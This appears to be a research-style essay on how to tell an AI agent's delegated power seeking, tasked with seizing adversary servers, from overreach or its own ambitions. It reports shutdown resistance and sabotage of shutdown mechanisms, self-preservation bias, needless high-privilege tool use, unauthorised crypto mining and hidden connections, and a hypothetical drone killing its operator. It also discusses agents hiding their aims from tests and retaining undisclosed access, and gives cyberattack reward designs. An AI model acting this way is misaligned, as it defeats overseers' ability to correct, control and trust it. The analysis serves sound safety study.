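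The percentages show how often losses occurred, not how large they were. The comparison with a random assistant also makes the bottom row harder to interpret, because a random assistant that can freeze people will presumably sometimes freeze the bystander. Unlike people, the bystanders never adapted to what was happening to them.

Yang and colleagues trained the assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned less reward. A command could not include the adversary in such a sum, because the operation is meant to reduce the adversary's power. It could include neutral parties if it accepted a less effective operation.

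### Penalising the agent's gains

If the worry is that an operation increases the agent's own power, an obvious remedy is to penalise the agent for increasing it. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed a method of this kind, called attainable utility preservation, to protect against badly specified rewards. A factory robot with the wrong reward might break expensive equipment, and correcting its reward afterwards would not repair the damage. The method rewards the agent for its main task while penalising changes in how well it could pursue a set of auxiliary goals. It produced cautious but effective behaviour even when the auxiliary goals were randomly generated.

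*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) sets out the penalty for taking action a in state s:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the best total reward the agent could get on auxiliary goal i after taking action a, and a₀ is a baseline action, normally doing nothing. The sum runs over all auxiliary goals. The method divides the penalty by a scaling term, multiplies it by λ (lambda), and subtracts the result from the agent's ordinary reward. λ sets how strict the method is.

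In the ten-machine example, each machine has one auxiliary goal, with a value of 1 if the machine is currently under control and 0 if it is not. Seizing four machines changes four of the ten values from 0 to 1, so the penalty is 4, or 0.4 after dividing by ten. If the mission earns a reward of 1, the agent does better by doing nothing whenever λ is above 2.5. A lower λ lets the mission go ahead, but the method still treats the assigned task as a side effect, because the penalty for taking a machine is the same whether or not the principal authorised it.

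The vertical bars in the formula cause a further problem by making the penalty apply to losses of ability as well as gains. According to *Calibrating Conservatism*, this helps avoid giving the agent an incentive to preserve particular capabilities. But once the agent has the four machines, doing nothing means keeping them. Handing them over would reduce what the agent can achieve and add another 0.4λ to its penalty, which discourages it from giving them up.

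Penalizing only the power the agent still holds when the operation ends avoids both problems. The penalty is zero if the agent disables the machines or hands them over, and 0.4λ if it keeps access. The agent can gain whatever power the task requires along the way, but it scores higher if it gives that power up by the end. If the order allows the agent to retain something, the principal can subtract that before calculating the penalty.

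This version does nothing about harm that the agent causes with its power during the operation, so limits on scope still have to cover that period. It also requires the operation to have a definite end, which intelligence collection often lacks, and an agent that could prolong its operation could put off the penalty indefinitely. Regular review dates would help. Detection is a harder problem, because the principal can penalise only the access it knows about, and it has trained the agent to hide access from people looking for it.

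According to *Calibrating Conservatism*, the original form of attainable utility preservation requires working out optimal behaviour for every auxiliary goal, offers no principled way to choose λ and gives no guarantee about how often the agent will violate a safety limit. The paper's method accepts other scores in place of the Q values and adjusts λ while the agent works, which guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This could make a penalty on retained access more practical, but a limit on the long-run rate is less reassuring when a single retained foothold could do serious damage.

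### What the critics' objections do to the measure

The ten-machine example depends on all ten goals being equally likely. If the adversary's real aim depends on one of the six machines it still has, it has lost nothing that matters to it, but if it mostly needed the four it lost, a score of 0.6 overstates its power. The same difficulty is why, in Tarsney's result, some pairs of options cannot be ranked by power.

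The proof uses a choice between two kinds of influence. With ten possible outcomes, for example, one option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving the rest at 1/12 each. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome prefers the first option, which guarantees this. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 1/4 chance instead of 1/9. Neither option therefore counts as more powerful.

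This objection does not apply to some comparisons. Under Tarsney's simplest definition, one position is more powerful than another if it allows everything the other does and something more. An agent that keeps access to four machines can use them or leave them alone, so it has more power than it would without them, regardless of the weights on the ten goals. The check for leftover access at the end of an operation is therefore fairly robust. But deciding whether it is worse for an agent to keep four minor machines or one important one requires a judgement about goals.

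Thorstad's criticisms are mostly aimed at a different use of the mathematics. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raises five objections to treating such theorems as evidence that AI will permanently disempower humanity:

- They prove something weaker, such as a tendency to keep options open.
- They model supposedly superintelligent agents with simple forms of reinforcement learning.
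- They assume almost nothing about the people who design the agents.
- They describe threats that may have easy technical fixes.
- They leave out moral understanding and motivation.

These are strong objections to a prediction about AI in general, but counting the machines an agent holds after an operation requires no such prediction. Thorstad objects that the theorems ignore the judgement designers would use to steer agents away from harmful goals, but the known intentions of the server agent's designers include teaching it to take control of other people's machines.

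A thought experiment in Thorstad's 2026 paper is a stronger objection to the measure itself. It replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in freely but never leave, and where it only counts sheep. Turner's theorems then imply that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland. Thorstad argues that if agents would go there, the threat has an easy fix. If they would instead notice that all of Dreamland's states are much the same, he argues, then counting states is not a good guide to their behaviour.

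A count of machines can be inflated in the same way. An agent confined to a thousand empty decoys would have an enormous score if each decoy counted as a separate goal. The ten-machine example avoids this only because each machine is assumed to serve a different and equally important purpose. In a real network, someone who understands it has to decide what each system is good for, and the score will be no better than that person's judgement.

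Thorstad also objects to drawing conclusions about an agent from shuffled versions of its values. Thorstad would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values of those two outcomes describes a robber, but it does not show that Thorstad could easily have become one. This is a persuasive criticism of predictions, but averaging over goals is still useful for estimating how useful an agent's access would be to someone who would misuse it, such as an enemy who hijacked the agent.

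POWER also does not measure an agent's actual aims. As Thorstad points out, an agent can seek POWER to benefit humanity or save the whales. An agent that holds four servers and intends to return them has the same POWER as one that intends to keep them.

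## Telling delegated power seeking from the agent's own

Suppose that on Friday evening the server agent still has access to the machine it seized. Its command can list and even quantify what the agent holds, but can't tell from this why the agent kept the access. Three kinds of agent would leave the same log. An agent seeking power only as instructed may have read a vague order as permission to stay. An overreaching agent may have stayed because it expects the defenders to retake the machine over the weekend and undo its work. An agent with goals of its own may have plans for the machine that are unrelated to what its command wants.

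To tell two motives apart, an observer needs a situation in which they would lead to different actions. If they would have led to the same action in every situation so far, they fit the record equally well, however long it is.

A model that misunderstands its task can also seem to have a motive of its own. Gerson and Aditya, who built more than 20 test environments to study why models act as they do, gave the language model DeepSeek R1 an arithmetic test. A document told it that if it scored above 50%, its developers would not deploy it and would make it unlearn things. R1 could score nearly 100%, but in about 60% of runs it scored 50% or less, as if to protect itself. Its written reasoning suggested that it had misunderstood the task. R1 often quoted a sentence about finding out whether it could be deployed, and concluded that the user wanted a low score. When Gerson and Aditya reworded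 the material in two different ways, low scores fell to 6.5% and 4.2% of runs, close to the rate of honest mistakes. One rewording also labelled the passage about consequences as something models should ignore, so part of that drop may have come from R1 obeying the label.

*Model Incrimination* concludes that behaviour alone cannot establish misalignment. According to UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, critics of safety testing argue that researchers find worrying behaviour by searching for it, which leaves unclear how often it occurs in ordinary use.

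### What own power seeking requires

An agent can be very good at seizing things without wanting them for itself. In a February 2025 essay, Carlsmith groups the prerequisites for the kind of AI power seeking that worries theorists under agency, motivation and incentives.

The agency conditions are that the agent can make and compare plans, that its plans drive its behaviour, and that it sticks to them long enough to carry them out. It must also consider "rogue" plans, which involve gaining or keeping power in problematic ways its designers did not intend. The motivation conditions are that the agent cares at least a little about causing some outcome in the world, and that it looks far enough ahead to gain power and then use it.

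An agent that can seize a defended server already meets most of these conditions, since it has to plan, follow through and aim at an outcome. Carlsmith thinks existing agents do all this at least weakly, but finds it harder to judge whether they consider rogue plans or look far enough ahead. These are the conditions that matter for the server agent, since an agent that cares only about holding the machine until Friday has no reason to keep it afterwards. The exception is an agent that has come to value power for its own sake, which would want to keep the machine even if it had no further use for it.

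Even an agent with long-term aims may decide that pursuing them is not worth the risk. Carlsmith compares the agent's best rogue option with its best alternative, using four attitudes:

- S, satisfaction, is how good the best non-rogue option is by the agent's own lights.
- A, ambition, is how much the agent values the power it would gain.
- I, inhibition, is how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way.
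- F, failure aversion, is how much it dislikes trying and failing.

Carlsmith does not combine these into a formula, but a simple one conveys the idea. If p is the agent's estimate of its chance of success, going rogue is rational when

pA − (1 − p)F − I > S

Carlsmith's example is an employee who could try to steal $10 million through her company's payment system. She has a 50% chance of success, and if she succeeds she will spend her life on the run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that having the money while on the run is worth 30 to her, keeping her job is worth 10, failure is worth −40, and lying and stealing are worth −5 whether or not she succeeds. The theft is then worth 15 − 20 − 5 = −10, which is less than her job, so she doesn't steal. If the company stops checking its accounts and her chance of success rises to 95%, the theft is worth 28.5 − 2 − 5 = 21.5, and she steals. Her values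 are the same in both cases, so her earlier honesty was evidence about the company's checks as much as about her.

The server agent is unusual because it already has the machine and may only have to avoid handing it over to keep it. Inhibitions about breaking into computers or deceiving people would offer little protection, since the command has asked the agent to do both.

### The drone that attacks its operator

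The best-known illustration of overreach is a story about a military test that never took place. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was ...* quotes the society's summary. In that summary, a simulated drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human operator making the final decision on each strike. The drone scored points for destroying sites, so it lost out on points whenever the operator refused a strike, and it killed the operator. After its trainers began deducting points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to stop it from striking.

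Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes a correction the society published on 2 June. Hamilton admitted he had misspoken and said the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. The Air Force also denied running any such simulation. Hamilton maintained that the outcome was plausible. The story is therefore not evidence of how real drones behave, but it still clearly illustrates how an agent could turn on its principal without having any ends of its own.

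The drone frees itself from the operator's veto without its principal's authorisation. It uses that freedom only to destroy missile sites, as the Air Force asked. Nothing in the story suggests that it cares about its own survival or would have any use for power after destroying the last site. It resists its principal in order to pursue the part of the principal's objective that earned points. The Air Force wanted sites destroyed only if the operator agreed, but the scoring left out that condition.

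Awarding points only for approved strikes would remove the drone's reason to kill the operator, because it would need the operator's approval to score. But the drone would then have a reason to seek more approvals, perhaps by making harmless sites look dangerous. The penalty in the story fails in a similar way, because the drone switches to a route the penalty does not cover. Carlsmith discusses this as the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem, and suspects it may be manageable if developers can instil a broad enough set of inhibitions, including one against doing anything the developers would not approve of. The War Zone asked why the designers would rely on points at all when they could make it impossible for the drone to attack friendly forces.

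Language models have done something milder in real experiments. For *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Several of the models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task.

### What each motive predicts

If the fictional drone cared only about destroying missile sites, it would have no reason to keep its operator silent once every site was destroyed. An observer could learn a lot by seeing whether it still tried to. The table lists this question and four others that can help to separate the motives.

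| Question | Delegated power seeking | Overreach | Own power seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the agent give up what it gained when the task ends? | Yes | Yes, once it considers the task finished | No, or only what the principal knows about |
| Is it indifferent whether it or the principal holds the asset, if both serve the task equally? | Yes | Yes | No, it prefers to hold the asset itself |
| Does it stop when the principal withdraws its authority, or when it learns that it never had any? | Yes | Not if the task is unfinished | Not if it expects to gain by continuing |
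| Does it take more than the task needs? | No | Yes, if the extra makes success more likely | Yes, including things of no use for the task |
| Does it acquire power in tasks without an adversary? | Only if the order calls for it | When that would help it finish | Whenever the gain seems worth the risk |

A refusal to stop is a sign of disobedience, but it is consistent with both overreach and the agent seeking power for itself. The two are easier to tell apart by looking at who holds the asset and whether the agent takes things that are useless for its task.

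### Giving power back

*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, a series of maths problems and asked them to shut down after submitting their answers. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs, and each OpenAI model complied in all 500 of its runs. In other versions, where the shutdown would have interrupted the problems, Gemini often tried to get around it. The models apparently acted to finish their work and not to keep running afterwards. But they had gained nothing during the task that they would lose by shutting down, so this is weak evidence about whether an agent would give up a server it had gained during its task.

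An agent may also fail to give power back for innocent reasons. Orders to collect intelligence often have no end date, and an agent can be bad at cleaning up. An orderly handover doesn't prove much either. The agent could surrender every account its command knows about and keep one its command doesn't, or it could give up a minor server because it expects a more important one next month. Someone other than the agent has to search for what it left behind.

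Testing whether an agent prefers to hold the asset itself takes more care. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, developed a method that could be adapted for this. They told a model that it was a deployed system, showed it the test scores of a slightly better candidate, and asked whether the candidate should replace it. They then gave the model the same scores but said it was the candidate. They counted a model as biased when it opposed the replacement as the deployed system but favoured it as the candidate. Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of 23 models did this more than 40% of the time. The rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4.

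A command could test the server agent in the same way, with two briefings that differ only in whether the agent or the command currently holds the server. Each would tell the agent that the mission will go equally well whoever holds the server, then ask who should hold it from now on. An agent that argued for itself under both briefings would be showing its own preference. But it would be hard to convince the agent that the mission will go equally well. An overreaching agent might sincerely, and perhaps correctly, think it could guard the server better than a slow human headquarters.

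A good result can also be misleading, because deference can look like impartiality. When Migliarini and colleagues used real benchmark scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the least biased model in the main experiment, agreed to let nearly any rival replace it, even one with worse results. The comparison between agent and principal would also miss an agent that favours other AI systems. Fortune reported in April 2026 on University of California research in which models acted to preserve one another. The set-up should therefore include the option of giving the server to another AI agent.

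### Stopping when told

The most extensive experiments test whether agents stop when told to. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a message telling the agent to stop into recorded sessions of software work and looked at how seven models responded. The agent could check whether the message carried a valid signature from its trusted operator. In 63,000 trials, agents failed to stop between 0.8% and 3.6% of the time, depending on where the sessions came from.

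Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which agents could not check who had sent the message. In another, they hid stop messages in the files and data that agents read during their work, where an outsider might plant them. The table shows the results for one set of tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Failed to stop when it could check the sender | Failed to stop when it could not check | Stopped for a planted message |
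|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

An agent in an enemy's network may receive fake stop orders from the defenders, who could easily defeat it if it obeyed every one. A loyal agent may therefore look as if it is defying its command when it ignores an order it cannot verify. A refusal is much stronger evidence of disloyalty if the agent has already confirmed that the order is genuine.

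Such refusals do occur. In recorded sessions of real developers' work, 60.8% of the failures to stop came after the agent received confirmation. Kimi K3, for instance, confirmed one order but postponed stopping, saying that its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". That looks like overreach, although Biyani and colleagues caution that the reasons an agent gives do not establish its motive.

Unclear instructions can produce the same behaviour. In Google DeepMind's experiment, Gemini learned partway through a set of maths problems that asking for the next one would shut it down. It asked for the problem straight away in 7% of runs. That rose to 84% when it had been told to allow a shutdown, and to 100% when it had also been told that the shutdown took priority over the task. It stayed at 100% when Gemini was also told that the developers would wipe and replace it. DeepMind concluded that ambiguity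 explained the behaviour better than a drive to survive. Schlatter and colleagues tried their own clearer wording, which reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it.

A critic replied in the comments that instrumental convergence predicts exactly this. In the critic's view, the model inferred that avoiding shutdown would help with its task, and only an explicit instruction outweighed that reasoning. Both sides can accept that the model overreached, but the critic's point matters more for the server agent. Commanders can give instructions for the conflicts they foresee, but an operation against a live opponent will produce others that the order doesn't cover.

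Missing authority is harder to test than withdrawn authority because nobody tells the agent that it lacks authority. The agent has to notice that its orders never covered a particular machine. It may carry on simply because someone has deceived it, as the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign deceived Claude.

### Taking more than the task needs

Computer security already has a standard for how much access is enough, the principle of least privilege. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies it to AI agents, which should have only the capabilities they need for their current task and gain more only with explicit authorisation.

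Many agents do not follow this principle when they have a choice. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks from fields such as business, education and healthcare. Each task came with six tools, any of which could do the job, but three carried more privilege than the others. Six models used a high-privilege tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of tasks. The highest rate was 64.9%, for the small model Qwen3-8B, while three models stayed below 10%.

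Failures made agents more likely to choose high-privilege tools. The low-privilege tools sometimes returned temporary errors unrelated to privilege, such as a lost connection. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool at the outset in 5 tasks, after trying one low-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. An agent that wanted privilege for its own sake would have had no reason to wait. GPT-5.2 seems instead to have become less confident that the low-privilege tools would work. The agents were allowed to use all six tools, so choosing a high-privilege one was not, strictly speaking, overreach.

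It can also be unclear what a task needs. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), the authority an agent needs may change as its work reveals new subgoals. A server agent facing determined defenders can nearly always give a reason for a second way in. It would find it much harder to explain why it had gained access to a bank in another country. How much an agent takes is therefore weaker evidence of its motive than whether what it takes is relevant to its task.

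When a task has no adversary, an agent's power seeking can't be explained by a need for an advantage over an opponent. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) describes a paper by a research team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, which was building an agent called ROME. The team found that, during training, ROME had tried to mine cryptocurrency without authorisation and had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. Neither action was requested or required for the tasks, according to the paper as reported by Tom's Hardware.

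The mining did not help with the assigned work, so overreach is a poor explanation for it. But reinforcement learning leads agents to try many things, and one that appears during training may not reflect a lasting tendency. A trained agent that kept acquiring resources across many unrelated tasks would be more worrying, though even then the cause could be an acquisitive habit with no plan behind it. Good behaviour in office work can also be falsely reassuring, since an agent asked to tidy a company's files may find nothing there worth taking.

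### An agent that hides its aims

The strongest objection to all five tests is that an agent seeking power for itself could pass them whenever it thought people were watching. Observation lowers its chance of success and makes failure more likely to have bad consequences for it, so on Carlsmith's account it may be rational for the agent to behave obediently until its odds improve. The server agent would be well prepared to do this because it has already learned to look harmless to an enemy's defenders.

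Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could get a perfect score in their experiments by manipulating its operator into never ordering a shutdown. They also tested only whether agents resist shutdown to complete goals given in the session, and an agent pursuing goals it had acquired in training might resist more. Migliarini and colleagues warn that optimising a model for a better score on their benchmark would hide the bias without removing its cause.

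Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they see signs of a test, but it is mixed. When Migliarini and colleagues told a reasoning version of Qwen3-30B that it was taking part in an evaluation, its rate of bias fell from 33.2% to 19.7%. The rate varied by about 15 percentage points between runs even without that message, so the drop could be chance. Gemini's suspicions about DeepMind's experiment seem to have had the opposite effect, since a model that treats a test as a puzzle may misbehave to solve it. In a third of the runs where Gemini did not comply at once, it considered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

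Successful concealment is also difficult, because an agent has to form long-term aims, recognise when it is being watched, and avoid giving itself away across many separate sessions. Agents that overreach, or that acquire things out of habit, have no particular reason to hide it, so the tests can still catch them. The tests are therefore worth running, but they become less reassuring as agents get better at long-term planning.

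More realistic tests would make concealment harder. Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. Their average estimate was at least 0.948 for transcripts built from standard software benchmarks, but 0.788 for those built from real developers' sessions. Genuine deployments scored 0.807, so the judges could hardly tell the session-based tests from real use. The agents under test might still notice signs that the judges missed. A weeks-long operation against a convincing enemy would also be much harder to stage than a software test.

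A command can reduce how much depends on the agent's motive. Carlsmith distinguishes motivation control, which shapes what an agent wants, from option control, which shapes what it can do, and points out that societies use both against crime. People teach children that stealing is wrong, and they lock their doors. A command could issue access that expires unless a person renews it, and have a separate team search for anything the agent left behind. These measures work best for access that the command issued, and are less reliable against an agent that specialises in gaining unauthorised access.

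The remaining possibility is to look inside the model. A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it reads and writes. Researchers can train a simple classifier, known as a probe, to detect activation patterns that accompany, for example, deception. They can also change the activations directly and see how the behaviour changes. Migliarini and colleagues cite work by Hua, Qin and others (2026) on using this second technique to make models that recognise tests act as if they were deployed. If that worked reliably, it would answer the objection, because an agent could no longer behave well only in tests.

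Probes face several obstacles for now. A probe needs labelled examples, and researchers have few if any confirmed cases of agents that developed hidden ambitions on their own. They can train models to have such ambitions, but a probe that works on those models may miss ambitions that arose differently. Deception is also part of the server agent's job, so a probe that detected it would flag an obedient agent throughout the operation unless it could tell whether the agent was deceiving the defenders or its own command. Even DeepMind's interpretability team, which specialises in examining models' internals, based its explanation of Gemini's resistance on the model's written reasoning and on changes to its instructions.

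## How training on adversarial tasks could teach an agent to acquire power

In 2024 Turner, who publishes online as TurnTrout, made an argument about training that is separate from his theorems about POWER. Those theorems do not cover what an agent learns when its developers reward it for seizing servers.

### Turner's argument

The argument has six premises:

1. People will set up AI systems to complete tasks autonomously and reliably.
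2. This will reinforce behaviours that complete tasks reliably, and those behaviours will generalise.
3. Many tasks involve gaining power.
4. The AI will complete these tasks by gaining power.
5. Training will therefore reinforce its power seeking again and again.
6. The parts of the network that training strengthens will probably favour gaining power for the AI itself, as well as for the user.

Turner concludes that the AI will probably seek power for itself when it can. In a shorter version on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, TurnTrout gives this only "a decent chance".

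The third premise is true by definition for the server agent, though it needs some defence for an agent that books flights. The fourth and fifth premises follow once developers train the server agent on successful operations. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the sixth premise.

Turner illustrates the result with an invented story. In a mild case, an AI reserves slightly more computing power than its experiments need, "just in case", and skims a little of the money it earns for its user into its own Bitcoin wallet. Apart from the skimming, each decision could be an innocent mistake. In a severe case, the AI copies itself to another computer cluster and explains, perhaps sincerely, that it will serve the user better if nobody can interrupt it. Neither case requires the long-term planning that Carlsmith lists among the conditions for an agent to go rogue, because the AI only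 has to keep finding reasons to take a bit more.

Turner compares this to sycophancy in chatbots. Developers reward answers that people approve of, and people tend to approve of flattery, so the models learn to flatter. The comparison makes the mechanism more plausible, but flattery was rewarded directly, whereas an agent that skims money for itself in training gets no extra reward for it and loses reward if anyone notices.

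### Turner's predictions so far

Turner made two predictions about AI systems built within three years, and admitted that both were imprecise. The first is that agents will be easier to steer towards power than towards other goals. The second is that they will seek power in situations unlike their training, but in ways that do not seem part of a larger plan.

Models are easy to steer towards power. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, added a short instruction to the end of 76 written scenarios and had another model judge the answers. When the instruction told Qwen3-30B Instruct to put finishing the task first and preserve its ability to act, 81.69% of its answers proposed or endorsed behaviour such as avoiding shutdown or gaining privileges. When the instruction demanded openness and obedience to overrides, 2.82% did. So a sentence or two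 could steer the model away from power as easily as towards it. Hoscilowicz did not try to steer the model towards other goals, a comparison needed to test the prediction, and the answers were text rather than actions.

The prediction about power seeking without a plan also has some support. The agent ROME mined cryptocurrency although no task called for it, and several models chose high-privilege tools they did not need. Unauthorised probing became more common during OpenAI's training. But ROME's mining happened during training, and an agent might probe a system or choose a stronger tool because it expects that to help with its task.

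The pseudonymous writer gwern made a similar objection under TurnTrout's forum post. Both predictions already seemed true to gwern, who thought a sensible agent would behave this way without valuing power in itself. gwern compared buying a little extra computing power to buying insurance, since the money is usually wasted but sometimes saves the task, and thought an agent that never took such precautions would be a poor one. If some part of the network does pursue power "intrinsically", gwern saw no reason to care, since any instrumental drive has to rest on something that acts without further reflection.

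This argument is persuasive about the predictions, which fit both explanations, but the distinction still matters to anyone trying to correct the agent. If the agent keeps spare access as insurance, it should stop once it is convinced that the access is useless, but if it takes access out of habit, it might continue. Keeping spare access as a precaution can also be overreach if the principal never authorised it.

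### What attackers earn in simulators

Turner's argument depends on what developers reward, and published simulators show this fairly clearly. Microsoft's CyberBattleSim simulates an intruder moving through a company's network after the initial break-in. The attacker tries to maximize its reward by discovering and taking ownership of machines, according to Microsoft's *Gamifying machine learning for stronger security and AI models* (2021). Each machine has a value. In an example from *Unveiling the Black Box* (2025), a domain controller, which manages logins for a whole network, is worth 100, and less critical machines are worth less.

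*Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense* (Walter, Ferguson-Walter and Ridley, 2021) gave the attacker 1,000 points for each machine it controlled and added 5,000 for winning, so controlling five machines was worth as much as winning. The attacker had to take over every machine on the route to the most valuable one, so it never had to distinguish machines the mission needed from machines that would only add to its score.

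C-CyberBattleSim, an extension of the simulator, offers three goals for attackers in its *Threat Models and Reward Function*: control, disruption and discovery. Under "control", the attacker aims to own as many machines as possible, and the exercise ends only when it has full privileges on every controllable machine within reach. The agent faces a long list of penalties for wasted effort, such as attacking a machine it already owns, but none for taking a machine without authority.

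An attacker's incentive to hold on to machines also depends on whether it earns points once, for capturing a machine, or continuously, for holding it. In the simulator from *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the attacker earns the value of each newly compromised machine, minus a penalty for its action. *Projecting Latent RL Actions* (2026) likewise gives no reward for repeating an outcome. In *CyGym* (2025), by contrast, the attacker's reward at each moment is the total value of all the devices it has compromised, and the defender loses the same amount. This reward gives the attacker a reason to keep every valuable device for as long as possible, even devices it has no further use for.

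The CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions, use a simulator called CybORG and mainly train defenders. Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, give the defender's reward for each turn of the second challenge:

R = −0.1(h − 1) − v − b − 10d

In this formula, h is the number of ordinary machines on which the attacker has full privileges, and v is the number of servers on which it does. The count h excludes one ordinary machine that the attacker always holds and the defender cannot clean. The value of b is 1 if the defender restores a machine that turn, and d is 1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server. Foley, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, say that CybORG rewards the adversary for every compromised machine, but the competition's attackers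 follow fixed rules and do not learn. *Deep hierarchical reinforcement agents for automated penetration testing* (2021) did train an attacker in CybORG, with a large reward for capturing a target called the flag and a small one for each machine it successfully attacked.

Instead of counting machines, TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4* deducts points from the defender when users cannot do their work and when the attacker gains access or does damage. The penalties depend on the mission. In one operational zone, the defender loses 1 point for a user's failed work before the mission begins and 10 while it is under way.

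*Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (2026) gives an attacking agent no reward for capturing individual machines. The agent earns 100 points for completing a data-theft mission, and loses 1 for each step and 10 for each failed action. If capturing a machine the mission doesn't require takes three steps, the agent benefits only if that machine raises the chance of success by more than three percentage points. This removes the reward for useless captures but still leaves a reason to make useful ones. However, an untrained agent acting almost at random may never complete the mission, so it has little to learn from. Small rewards for intermediate progress solve that problem, but in an intrusion the obvious form of progress to reward is capturing another machine.

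### How one update reinforces surplus access

The agents in these simulators are mostly small networks that learn from nothing but the reward. Developers often train language-model agents with a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the agent attempts the same task several times and the algorithm compares the scores:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

Here rᵢ is the score of attempt i, m is the group's average score, and s is the standard deviation of the group's scores, which measures how widely they vary. Aᵢ is the attempt's "advantage". In the simplest version, the algorithm applies the same advantage to every action in the attempt. A positive advantage makes all the actions more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

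Suppose the server agent makes four attempts, scoring 1 if it captures the right server and 0 if it fails. Two attempts succeed, so the scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. In the second successful attempt, the agent also takes three spare credentials and never uses them. Since every action in that attempt has an advantage of +1, the update reinforces taking the spare credentials as much as capturing the server.

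The developers could subtract 0.1 from the agent's score for each spare credential. The scores are then 1, 0.7, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.425 and a standard deviation of about 0.438. The advantages are about +1.31, +0.63, −0.97 and −0.97. The update still reinforces the attempt with the spare credentials, though now about half as strongly as the clean one.

A single training update won't make an agent habitually take spare credentials. If taking them has no effect on success, the agent will have taken them as often in failed attempts as in successful ones. Without a penalty for taking them, the updates that encourage the habit and those that discourage it will then cancel out on average. The habit will grow steadily only if taking spare credentials correlates with success. In a real intrusion it often would, because some of them would turn out to open something the mission needed.

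The penalty also has the most effect once the agent succeeds reliably and sometimes does so without taking spares. If all four attempts succeed and only one took spares, that attempt has an advantage of about −1.73, and the update discourages everything in it. The penalty has the least effect early in training, when successes are rare and the habit of taking spares may be forming. If only two of the four attempts succeed and both took three spares, the scores are 0.7, 0.7, 0 and 0. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as without it.

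A real experiment with GRPO is consistent with this account. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on 500 factual questions, which usually called for a web search, and 500 maths problems, which called for running code. They attached an irrelevant label to the factual questions. When they later attached it to school maths problems, the agent searched the web on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% without the label. The searches didn't help, but the reward depended only on the final answer, so the agent wasn't penalised for them. An agent trained without labels rarely searched on maths problems, which suggests that useless actions spread mainly when something in training associates them with success.

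Yang and colleagues then penalized the agent 0.5 for each tool call that an AI judge considered unnecessary. Searches on the labelled problems fell to 0.2%, and accuracy did not fall. A judge can easily tell that a sum does not need a web search, but it would have far more trouble deciding whether an operation against live defenders needed a second way in. The agent developed the unwanted habit only for web search, which it had learned to use well, and not for code, where it made little progress. Agents may therefore be more prone to such habits in the skills they have mastered.

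Penalizing excess does not necessarily make an attacking agent less effective. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026), a language model was trained to gain higher privileges on test machines. When it was rewarded only for success, its success rate on unfamiliar cases peaked at 88.0%. When it was also penalized for excess, the rate reached 90.0%.

Rewarded behaviour can also extend to similar actions that earn no reward. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that earned 0.02 points for each message it sent. It learned to send duplicate messages, but it also began writing duplicate diary entries, which earned no points. This is a trivial example of the kind of generalisation that Turner's argument depends on.

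### Three tendencies with the same training record

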